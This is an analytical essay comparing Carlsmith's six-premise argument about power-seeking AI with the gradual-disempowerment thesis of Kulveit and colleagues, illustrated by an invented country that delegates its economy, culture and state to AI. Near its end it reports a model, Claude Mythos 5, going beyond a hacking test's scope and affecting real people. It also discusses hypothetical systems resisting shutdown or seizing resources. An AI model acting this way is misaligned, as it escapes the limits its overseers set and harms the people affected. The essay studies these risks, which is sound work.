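# Gradual disempowerment through delegation and the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI

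## The six-premise argument from power-seeking AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could take control of humanity's future, or people could gradually give them control by delegating tasks and decisions. The best-known formal argument for AI risk, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out in six premises, concerns AI systems taking control. It is much less clear whether the premises also cover people giving them control.

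Carlsmith made the argument in a long report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report is dated April 2021 and appeared on the open research archive arXiv in 2022. In March 2023, Carlsmith announced a version less than half as long for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume. Both critics and sympathisers use the argument as a standard statement of the worry. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls it a leading formulation, although he thinks its main support fails. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, count the problem of power-seeking as one of "two influential arguments" that AI could be catastrophic.

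### The premises

The argument has a deadline, the year 2070. In plain words, it runs:

1. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".
2. There will be strong incentives to build APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
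4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact. Carlsmith's threshold is more than $1 trillion of damage between them, in 2021 dollars, or roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

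Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" broadly in premise 2. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants them to be flammable. Similarly, developers could have incentives to build APS systems just because that turned out to be the cheapest way to automate a job.

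"In aggregate" matters just as much in premise 5, because it means that no single AI system has to disempower humanity on its own. Carlsmith compared this to humans and chimpanzees in a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. Humans as a whole dominate chimpanzees, even though no individual human ever took over from them.

Each premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it. Someone who doubts that APS systems will exist by 2070 can still find premise 4 likely, since premise 4 concerns only what would happen if the first three came true. This structure lets Carlsmith multiply:

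P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The vertical bar means "given", and on his 2021 figures the product came to about 5 per cent.

### What the terms mean

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Money is an everyday example. Movable blocks and ramps were a form of power in an experiment where OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps, but both learned to seize them, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away where the seekers could not use them.

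An APS system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some task that brings significant power in today's world, such as hacking. Several smaller systems working together can meet this condition.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo does this and a thermostat does not. Nor does a program that merely writes out a business plan on request, unless it chooses its output in order to promote some objective.
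- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and would use the answer in its planning. AlphaGo fails here, because its model ends at the edge of the board.

In this argument, a system's behaviour is misaligned only if its designers did not intend it and the fault lies in the system's objectives. For example, a system built to make money on the stock market might lose money because it misjudged a share. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the behaviour is not misaligned, because the system was pursuing the right objective badly. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence, whereas cleverly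 stealing from the company would be misalignment. He admits in his report that he has no rigorous way to separate failures of objectives from other failures, and he expects the line to be hard to draw in some cases.

Much misaligned behaviour does not threaten humanity as a whole. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives leads it to supply only town A in certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but humanity's future is not at stake, because the system is not trying to extend or protect its influence. By contrast, the system would be engaging in *misaligned power-seeking* if it hacked into other computers to get better at supplying town A, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. Misaligned power-seeking means active efforts, caused by problems with a system's objectives,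 to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

A system is *fully PS-aligned* ("PS" for power-seeking) if it would never do this in response to any input that the laws of physics allow. It is *practically PS-aligned* if it never does so on the inputs it will receive. If the grid controller would resist removal only during a kind of storm that never reaches its region, it is practically but not fully PS-aligned. Carlsmith's premises require only that practical PS-alignment fail. Engineers can secure practical PS-alignment by improving the objectives so that the system behaves well on more inputs, or by controlling which inputs reach it. The fewer inputs the system behaves well on, the more tightly they must control what it receives.

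### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* would explain why a controller fixated on town A might also seek computing power or freedom from supervision. It is the claim that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so capable planners with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. The best-known statements of the idea are by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). The standard example is staying in operation, since a system that has been switched off can't achieve any goal. Other examples are acquiring resources and keeping one's goals from being altered.

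In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system behaves in misaligned ways by planning strategically for problematic objectives, then by default one should expect it to seek power in misaligned ways too. He offers this as an empirical generalisation with possible exceptions. For example, a grid controller might scheme on behalf of town A but never consider plans that involve gaining power. He doubts this would be easy to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking something obvious from its own model of the world.

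The claim also explains why the definition of an APS system includes strategic awareness. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, doubted that strategic awareness mattered much. Carlsmith replied that the concept "is crafted to play the necessary role" in the argument from instrumental convergence. A planner must be able to represent the benefits of power to have a reason to seek it.

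The simplest argument for convergence relies on counting options. Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes, A, B and C, and an observer knows nothing about the ranking. One move leads to A, and the other lets the agent choose between B and C later. Either B or C comes top in two thirds of the possible rankings, so the observer should bet that the agent will make the move that keeps more outcomes open.

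*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) develops a far more general version. Its agents maximise expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events, and their goals are drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal on several definitions of power. He also proves that in many situations no such definition ranks all the agent's options, so an observer who does not know the agent's goals cannot predict its choice just from the tendency to seek power. The prediction is better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The result therefore supports Carlsmith's argument most where one system could dominate, and less where many systems each gain a little power, which premise 5 also allows.

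Thorstad presses on a different point, and separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, and pursuing it in ordinary ways falls far short of seeking world domination.

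These distinctions show which of the six premises depend on convergence. Premises 1 and 2 do not, since they are only that systems of the kind it applies to could exist and that people would have reason to build them. Premise 3 does, because if nearly every useful objective gives a planner some reason to seek power, designers have few safe objectives to choose from. Premise 4 depends on convergence for the step from flawed objectives to actual power-seeking. Thorstad holds that premises 5 and 6 need the third and strongest claim. That seems right for premise 5, but premise 6 is about how bad the disempowerment would be if it happened, so it depends on convergence only through premise 5.

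Thorstad thinks the usual evidence is far too weak to support the strongest claim. Much of it comes from simple systems, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but instead collected keys and ignored the chests. A system would disempower humanity for the sake of a goal only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment or valued something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

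That exchange proves less than Thorstad suggests, because Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand what people want. He worries about whether they will pursue it for its own sake, and a good answer to a hypothetical question cannot settle that. But Thorstad is right that premise 5 needs more than a general tendency to find power useful.

### A flaw and a gap in coverage

If Thorstad's objection succeeds, he has found a flaw in the argument, meaning that a premise is false or lacks support, or that the conclusion does not follow. An argument without flaws can still have a *gap in coverage*, which is a route to the same conclusion that its premises do not describe.

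The difference is easy to state in probabilities. Let C be an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2070. Then

P(C) = P(C, and all six premises are true) + P(C, and at least one premise is false)

Carlsmith's multiplication estimates the first term. A flaw in the argument is a reason to revise that term, while a gap is a reason to examine the second term without changing the first. Refuting a premise therefore does not show that humanity is safe.

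The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws the same distinction in its guidance on the risk models that power plants use. It separates uncertainty about a model's numbers and structure from completeness uncertainty, which comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. For example, analysts who estimate every pump failure correctly but never model earthquakes will have an incomplete figure for the plant's risk, even though their figure for pumps is sound. When analysts know about an omission, the NRC says they can either extend the model or show by a conservative calculation that the missing item could not add much risk. Some factors stay out because analysts have not recognised them or do not agree on how to model them, and the guidance gives the effects of organisational factors as an example.

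Carlsmith knew that his premises left out some scenarios, and he called estimates based on them lower bounds. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of premise 2, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Soares suspected that a chain of six claims makes the total probability too low. In their exchange, Carlsmith said the main candidates for scenarios his premises missed were cases where the incentives are weaker than he assumed and cases where alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway". He did not think such cases made up most of the risk from power-seeking.

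All of those cases still involve AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith deliberately excluded from his estimate any catastrophe that does not centre on misaligned power-seeking. He reasoned that a system that seeks no power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not fight to keep that power when people try to stop it. He therefore found it hard to see how people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. This argument is persuasive as long as AI systems hold little power to begin with. In gradual disempowerment, where people lose their influence through many separate handovers, the systems could already hold a great deal of power, and people might no longer have the means to take it back.

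## How delegation could cost people their influence over the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the best-known account of that possibility, argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system tried to take control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published it in January 2025 and presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. By October 2026, the idea had reached a mainstream audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

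Any such loss of influence would come from *delegation*, which means giving an AI system a task or decision together with the authority to act on it. A shop delegates if it lets an AI system place orders with suppliers, but not if it only asks the system which supplier is cheapest. *Cumulative delegation* happens when many people and institutions delegate, with a combined effect that nobody decided on.

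### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit and his co-authors discuss *societal systems*, large structures such as the economy, culture or a state that people shape and that shape their lives. People influence these systems in two ways.

*Explicit influence* is deliberate, as when voters remove a government or customers boycott a company. *Implicit influence* arises because a system needs people's work and cooperation, whether or not anyone is trying to change it. For example, a factory owner must pay enough to attract workers, and a government that wants tax revenue must keep enough people healthy and working. Both have to give people some of what they want, even if they don't care about their welfare.

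Explicit influence would often be weak without implicit influence behind it. A strike is deliberate, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Customers can boycott a company only if they have money to spend, and most of them get it from wages. An election result depends partly on soldiers and officials who would refuse an order to ignore it. People could therefore keep every formal right they have today and achieve much less by using them.

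Kulveit and colleagues call a societal system "aligned" when it broadly produces what people want. Carlsmith's PS-alignment is different because it concerns power-seeking by individual AI systems. An economy could drift away from what people want even if every AI system in it were practically PS-aligned.

### The six claims

The argument has six claims of its own:

1. People live among societal systems that they influence and that shape their future. Today these systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
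2. Explicit and implicit influence keep the systems that way. Implicit influence is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
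5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems at once, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

None of these claims includes a deadline or concerns what an AI system is trying to achieve. Carlsmith's argument requires systems with flawed objectives, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence even if "each individual AI system successfully follows" its local goals.

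Claims 3 and 4 describe separate mechanisms. Under claim 3, a system has less reason to serve people once it no longer needs them. Under claim 4, replacing people with AI strengthens the effect of incentives that are already harmful. For example, a news site that earns money from clicks has a reason to publish misleading headlines, but its human editors may do so half-heartedly or without much skill. If the owner replaced them with an AI system told to maximise clicks, the headlines would probably become more misleading. This could happen even in a society that still relied on people for nearly everything else.

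### The economy

Payments for work make up roughly 60 per cent of national income. Firms pay this money because they need workers, who spend it on things like food, housing and holidays. Other firms make those things because workers will pay for them. As a result, millions of people influence what the economy produces, although most are only trying to earn a living.

Earlier machines did not break this circuit, because people who lost one kind of work could usually move to another that machines could not do. Kulveit and his co-authors think AI is different because it could compete with people at almost all mental work, including most of the new jobs it creates. A company can also copy a trained AI system in minutes, while raising and educating a person takes about two decades. If employers and governments expect AI to overtake people, they may cut back on education and training before it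 does, which would make people even less competitive.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is mainly about how chatbots can distort individual users' judgement, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents.

Competition would push firms to hand over decisions as well as labour to AI. Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI system choose suppliers and agree prices, while its rival requires a manager to approve each contract. If the system is as good as the manager and much faster, the chain will have lower costs, and the rival must drop the approval step or lose customers. Both firms could remove managers to stay in business even if nobody in them thought it was good for society. In their lay summary of the conference paper, Kulveit and his co-authors extend this argument to decision-makers at every level, and expect those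 who accept delegation to replace those who resist it.

Falling wages would not by themselves end human control of the economy. If the owners of firms and AI systems collected what workers used to earn, people as a whole would still receive all the income. Inequality would rise drastically, but a small group of people would still be in charge. Humanity as a whole would lose influence only if the owners also stopped making the important decisions. Competition could bring this about, since an owner who insists on approving each investment may earn less than one who leaves investment to a faster and better-informed system. Owners could end up with a legal right to the profits of businesses they no longer understand well enough to direct.

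If people account for a smaller share of spending, firms also have less reason to make what people want. They can earn more by supplying machinery, computing power and energy to other firms. In the extreme case, automated firms might trade only with each other.

### Culture

Culture includes the beliefs, customs, stories and art that people pass on to each other. Until recently, ideas could spread only through people. People had to remember a song, for example, and like it enough to sing it to others. This gave people implicit influence over culture, because customs that regularly ruined their followers tended to disappear.

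Culture's dependence on people to adopt and spread it was never a strong filter against harmful ideas and practices. Duelling lasted for centuries, and there have always been people willing to spread propaganda. But Kulveit and his co-authors need only the weaker claim that this dependence kept culture somewhat closer to human interests than it would otherwise have been.

AI could weaken that dependence at each stage as an idea spreads. One system might write an article, a second decide how prominently to display it, a third summarize it, and a fourth quote the summary. An idea could go through this loop many times before any person judged it, and the ideas that lasted would be those that AI systems tended to pass on. AI systems could also try out thousands of versions of a political slogan in a day, while a society may need years to learn to distrust a new kind of persuasion.

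People would also lose some explicit influence. Editors, teachers and critics deliberately decide which ideas deserve attention, and AI could take over these jobs. AI companions could also replace some of the private conversations in which people form their opinions. A company that earns money from long conversations has a reason to build a companion that keeps people talking, even if this isolates them from their friends. This is the mechanism of claim 4, and the companion would be doing what the company wanted.

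*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the "entry point of the disempowerment spiral", because culture shapes the values with which people govern the economy and the state. On this view, a distorted culture leads to bad politics and then to bad regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. The loop is plausible, but it could start at any point. For example, a firm could replace its purchasing staff with AI to cut costs even if culture were not distorted. *Memetic Capture* also presents the effects of social media algorithms on elections and public trust as proof that the process has begun, but the only work it cites for this dates from 2014.

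### The state

A state needs taxes, soldiers and officials, and it has so far had to get nearly all of them from its people, which gives them some implicit influence. A government that relies on taxes from workers loses money if those workers are sick, uneducated or on strike. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials can delay an order they think is illegal, tell journalists about it, or resign.

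AI could replace the workers, soldiers and officials a government depends on. The government could tax the profits of automated firms, send drones instead of soldiers, and let software assess claims and issue fines. It could do all this without wanting to oppress anyone. AI might process benefit claims faster and more fairly than people do, and a state that refused to use it could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. But soldiers can disobey orders that violate their conscience, which is a check on the government. Replacing them with AI systems that worked as intended and reliably obeyed would remove that check.

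According to the lay summary, AI could also give states "unprecedented influence over human culture and behavior", which would make it harder for citizens to organise. The government would then need its citizens less and have more control over them. Elections could continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring them.

Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state that relies on AI to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from natural resources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. Such a government can pay its army and officials even if its citizens produce little, so it has less reason to bargain with the public. Scholars disagree about how strongly oil income affects democracy. The comparison is also imperfect, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and a state that ran on AI might not.

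*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty", which is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for a high standard of living. Saudi Arabia is more useful as an example of a country whose citizens live fairly comfortably but have very little say in how it is governed. If AI does to other states what oil may have done there, poverty will not be a reliable warning sign.

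### Why the systems might not correct each other

People have often used one societal system to repair another. When factory owners mistreated workers in the nineteenth century, voters and reformers got parliaments to pass labour laws. So if AI weakened people's position in the economy, they could try to protect themselves through the state, or through a culture that valued human work.

According to claim 5, this becomes harder when all the systems are changing in the same direction. Companies that profit from replacing people have an incentive to lobby against laws that would stop them and to persuade the public that replacement is good. The more people they replace, the more money they have for both. Meanwhile, the people who want protection have lost wages that could have funded a campaign, and they can't strike because they no longer have jobs.

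*Gradual Disempowerment* uses redistribution as an example of how a remedy for lost economic influence can reduce people's political influence. Suppose that AI has taken most jobs, and the state responds by taxing AI firms and paying every citizen an income. People can still buy food and pay rent, but they now depend on the state for nearly everything. The state, which their taxes used to fund, needs very little from them. If a later government cuts the payments, they cannot threaten to withhold taxes or labour, because they no longer supply either.

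The same difficulty affects the remedy in *Token Taxes*, a tax on AI use measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. The paper recommends that governments pass the tax early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but a successful tax would also make the state's income depend on AI instead of on its citizens, and *Token Taxes* gives that shift as the reason governments would stop caring about citizens.

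People can keep explicit influence over the state after they stop working, even if they depend on it for income. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, yet politicians are afraid to offend them because they vote in large numbers. But other people in those countries still pay taxes, staff ministries and serve in the army, so the example does not show that a whole population could stop working and keep its influence. The thesis depends heavily on whether votes would still influence the state if nobody did those things.

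In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the thesis leaves out resistance. He says that all of its feedback loops make matters worse, and that it portrays a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause major upheaval, perhaps before the AI exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

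Kulveit and his co-authors ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily", for the reasons that lead them to claim 5. They could also accept Roland's image of a door that people choose to walk through, because in cumulative delegation no one chooses where everyone ends up. Jedlička is right, however, that they say much more about why resistance might fail than about when it would succeed. A strike wave or a ban would be much more likely to succeed while firms still needed workers than later. The thesis is therefore more convincing as an account of what could happen if people responded slowly than as a forecast that they will respond slowly.

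### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

Suppose a country's total income grows tenfold while the share going to ordinary people falls from 60 per cent to 12 per cent. If total income started at 100, ordinary people's income would double from 60 to 120. Many of them would probably say that things were going well, even though their share had fallen by four-fifths.

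The difference would look like this in each system:

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Household incomes rise, but people direct a shrinking share of spending and investment. | People cannot afford food, housing or energy. |
| Culture | People have more to read, watch and talk about than ever, but little effect on which ideas spread. | Harmful ideas spread widely, and people can no longer reason together well enough to reject them. |
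| State | Public services work well and elections continue, but votes change little. | The state neglects or mistreats its citizens, and they cannot stop it. |

Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment because some important things are scarce. A richer economy can make more televisions for everyone but not much more land. When buyers compete for a fixed supply, how much each can get depends on their share of total spending. The people in the example have twice as much money as before, but automated businesses that want the same land for data centres and power stations could still outbid them for their homes and farms. According to the lay summary, the process could end in human extinction, since keeping people alive and flourishing takes a substantial part of the world's resources.

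Delegation does not have to lead to either kind of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate to lawyers, doctors and civil servants while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has the authority. It counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. They might still be numerous and prosperous, with their formal authority intact.

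### Forerunners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was one of several earlier writers who had parts of the idea. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a slow catastrophe that he called "going out with a whimper". He observed that machine learning is better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than the goals people really care about, such as preventing crime. As AI became more powerful, companies, police forces and legislatures would keep improving their numbers until the numbers had little to do with reality. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. Christiano said this would happen if researchers failed to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and his co-authors think that disempowerment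 could follow even if researchers solved it.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made delegation the central relationship between people and AI. They pointed out that most technical safety research dealt with one person delegating to one AI system, a situation they expected to be short-lived. Once a powerful system worked, other people would want a share of the control, and its makers and their competitors would have reasons to copy it. Many people would then be delegating to many systems, whose interactions nobody had planned. As a small example of what could go wrong, they gave the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms played a part. As a reason for optimism, they gave the 1987 international agreement to phase out chemicals that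 damage the ozone layer, reached only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. Their main concern was human extinction, so they said less about people who survive but lose their influence.

A year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that AI could cause a catastrophe cumulatively. She contrasted "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her main illustration is set in 2040, when manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have all been making each other worse. Both accounts describe gradual change across several systems, but Kasirzadeh's ends in a breakdown, while in gradual disempowerment the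 economy and the state might keep working smoothly with people no longer in charge of them.

### An invented country

The following country is invented, as a test case for Carlsmith's six premises. At the start, people make nearly all of its important decisions, and labour receives 60 per cent of national income. Over the next fifteen years, the country delegates in three stages:

- **Years 1 to 5.** Firms let AI systems do their purchasing and hiring. The first firms to do so cut their costs, and most of the others follow within a few years to avoid losing customers.
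- **Years 6 to 10.** AI systems take over most news and teaching. Readers like the news because it is free and covers their own town, and parents like the lessons because their children's marks improve.
- **Years 11 to 15.** The government hands over tax collection, benefits and policing. Tax evasion falls, claimants get their money on time, and the police solve more burglaries.

Every system does what its owner asked, and none lies to its owner, acquires unauthorised resources or resists being switched off. The firms, publishers, schools and ministries made thousands of separate decisions to delegate, many of them sensible, but no parliament voted on them as a whole.

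By the end of year fifteen, labour's share of income has fallen to 15 per cent. The economy has grown quickly, and the government taxes automated firms to pay every household an allowance, so few people are poorer than they were. Most of the former purchasing managers, reporters, teachers, tax inspectors and police officers have retired or forgotten their skills, and hardly anyone has trained to replace them.

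In year sixteen, voters elect a government that promises to put people back in charge of all these tasks. The constitution allows this, and the AI systems that run the ministries begin to carry out the government's instructions. The firms warn that they will lose their export markets if they go back to human buyers and recruiters. The firms' taxes pay for the household allowance, and most voters follow the dispute through news that AI systems write for publishers who oppose the change.

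## Premises 1 to 4: capable systems, incentives and misaligned power-seeking

Over fifteen years, people in the invented country handed most of their important decisions to AI systems, and none of those systems lied, stole or resisted shutdown. For each premise in this section, it matters both whether the premise is true in that country and whether events would have gone differently if it were false, because a premise can be true without having affected what happened.

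The exact wording matters too, because Carlsmith (2021) chose narrow terms in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to examine "a very specific type of worry", knowing there were others.

### Premise 1: systems good enough to replace people

Premise 1 is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. This could well be true in the invented country, but most of the delegation there could have happened even if the premise were false.

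An APS system must outperform the best humans at some task that brings significant power. An employer could benefit from replacing workers with a much less capable system. Suppose a purchasing manager costs a supermarket chain $80,000 a year, and an AI system that is about as good as an average manager costs $8,000. The chain would save money by replacing all its managers, including those who are better than the system. Even a slightly worse system would save money if its extra mistakes cost less than $72,000 a year for each manager it replaced.

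Many jobs can also be done by systems with no awareness of power. Carlsmith did not count the self-driving cars of 2021 as strategically aware, because their models of the world covered little more than maps and nearby traffic. A system that checks benefit claims against rules is even further from an APS system, since it may not plan at all. Yet a government could let it decide whether millions of people receive their benefits.

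Carlsmith expected many such systems to exist. He pointed out that tasks like translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, that specialised tools often beat general ones, and that developers might avoid APS systems because of the danger. If APS systems were not especially useful, he wrote, this would be "a substantial source of comfort". That is reasonable if the worry is misaligned power-seeking, but it does not ease the worry about delegation, because simple systems can replace workers too. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs".

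However, simple systems probably could not take over everything. Running a police force requires anticipating how criminals will react, and negotiating an export deal requires understanding what the other side wants and what would give it leverage. An AI system that did these jobs as well as the best people would probably count as an APS system. So delegation can begin, and become extensive, before premise 1 is true, but a society that delegated nearly all its important decisions would probably have APS systems.

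### Premise 2: building a system and giving it authority

Premise 2 is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith thought it 80 per cent likely if premise 1 was true, mainly because planning and an understanding of the wider world help with many tasks. Most of these incentives also drive delegation. If a system would make purchasing cheaper for supermarkets, they have a reason to use it and developers have a reason to build and sell it.

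Carlsmith noted that humans could keep doing some parts of an automated job, including supervision, and that this might be a useful check. But he thought there could be "efficiency pressures towards more and more complete automation" as people increasingly limited what the systems could do. He added in a footnote that if a person's contribution does not meaningfully constrain a system, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI provides it. For example, a manager who must approve 400 contracts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the system that drafts them makes most of the decisions even though she signs every contract.

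Carlsmith saw this pressure as a reason to expect APS systems, and thought the danger would come later, if those systems sought power. Kulveit and colleagues see the removal of people as already part of the danger.

The incentive to build a system is distinct from the incentive to give it authority. Carlsmith combined the two when he first stated premise 2, which refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but he mentioned only building when he estimated the premise's probability. The difference hardly affects his argument, because premise 4 requires deployment anyway. It matters more for delegation, because either incentive can exist without the other. A hospital might pay a great deal for an excellent diagnostic system in a country where the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis. Developers would then have a strong incentive to build the system, but the hospital could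 not legally give it authority. Conversely, a city could let a crude twenty-year-old program issue parking fines because hearings with human officials are expensive, and nobody would have to build anything new.

Some incentives to hand authority to AI have little to do with how capable it is. Kulveit and colleagues observe that employers must pay social security contributions for human workers and follow rules on their wages and safety, while few comparable rules apply to AI systems. They also suggest that governments may like AI officials that take no bribes, build no power base of their own and never refuse an order for reasons of conscience. A government could want such officials even if they did the work no better than people.

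Premise 2 is therefore true in the invented country, or could easily be, but the incentive to give systems authority was the one that changed the country most. A law could weaken that incentive without making APS systems less profitable to build. If the country had enforced a rule requiring human approval for large contracts, developers could still have sold their systems abroad.

### Premise 3: the difficulty of alignment

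Premise 3 is that practically PS-aligned APS systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.

Every AI system in the invented country is practically PS-aligned. Premise 3 could still be true there, since engineers may have found alignment extremely hard and succeeded after years of expensive work. But even if they found it easy, firms would have replaced their managers with AI, and ministries their inspectors. The country first departs from Carlsmith's argument here, because he needs premise 3 to explain how dangerous systems come into use, and no system in this country is dangerous in his sense.

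Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40 per cent, assuming that premises 1 and 2 were true. In the other 60 per cent of cases, APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, but building aligned ones is not much harder than building misaligned ones that are attractive to deploy. His argument does not apply to those cases, but delegation could continue in all of them.

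Better alignment reduces the risk that Carlsmith is worried about, but it might speed up delegation because it removes an ordinary reason for keeping people in charge. Carlsmith observed that if designers could not give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, the result would be poor sales rather than widespread harm to pets. He also cited an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Unreliable behaviour therefore discourages people from using AI. A ministry that would never let an erratic system pay benefits might hand the job to one that had made no serious mistakes in five years.

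Carlsmith knew that some researchers saw a wider problem. Andrew Critch had urged researchers to focus on many people delegating to many AI systems. In a footnote, Carlsmith disagreed and said he would feel "*substantially* better" if researchers could reliably align single systems with their designers' intentions, but he did not argue the point. Kulveit and colleagues hold that methods for aligning individual systems "are not sufficient". These positions are compatible, since aligning individual systems could reduce the danger without eliminating it, but the two sides disagree about how much danger would remain.

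### The first three premises in late 2026

By late 2026, there was some direct evidence on these premises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's AI models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their finding of low risk therefore rests mainly on premise 1 still being some way from coming true, and gives little reason to doubt premise 3.

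It may not last long either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research and development. Premise 2 is the least doubtful of the three, since Anthropic was already using its most capable models for its own work.

A hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, bears on premise 3. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Going beyond the scope of a test is not necessarily power-seeking, but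 it shows that a very capable system may not stay within the limits people set.

### Deployment as a launch or a process

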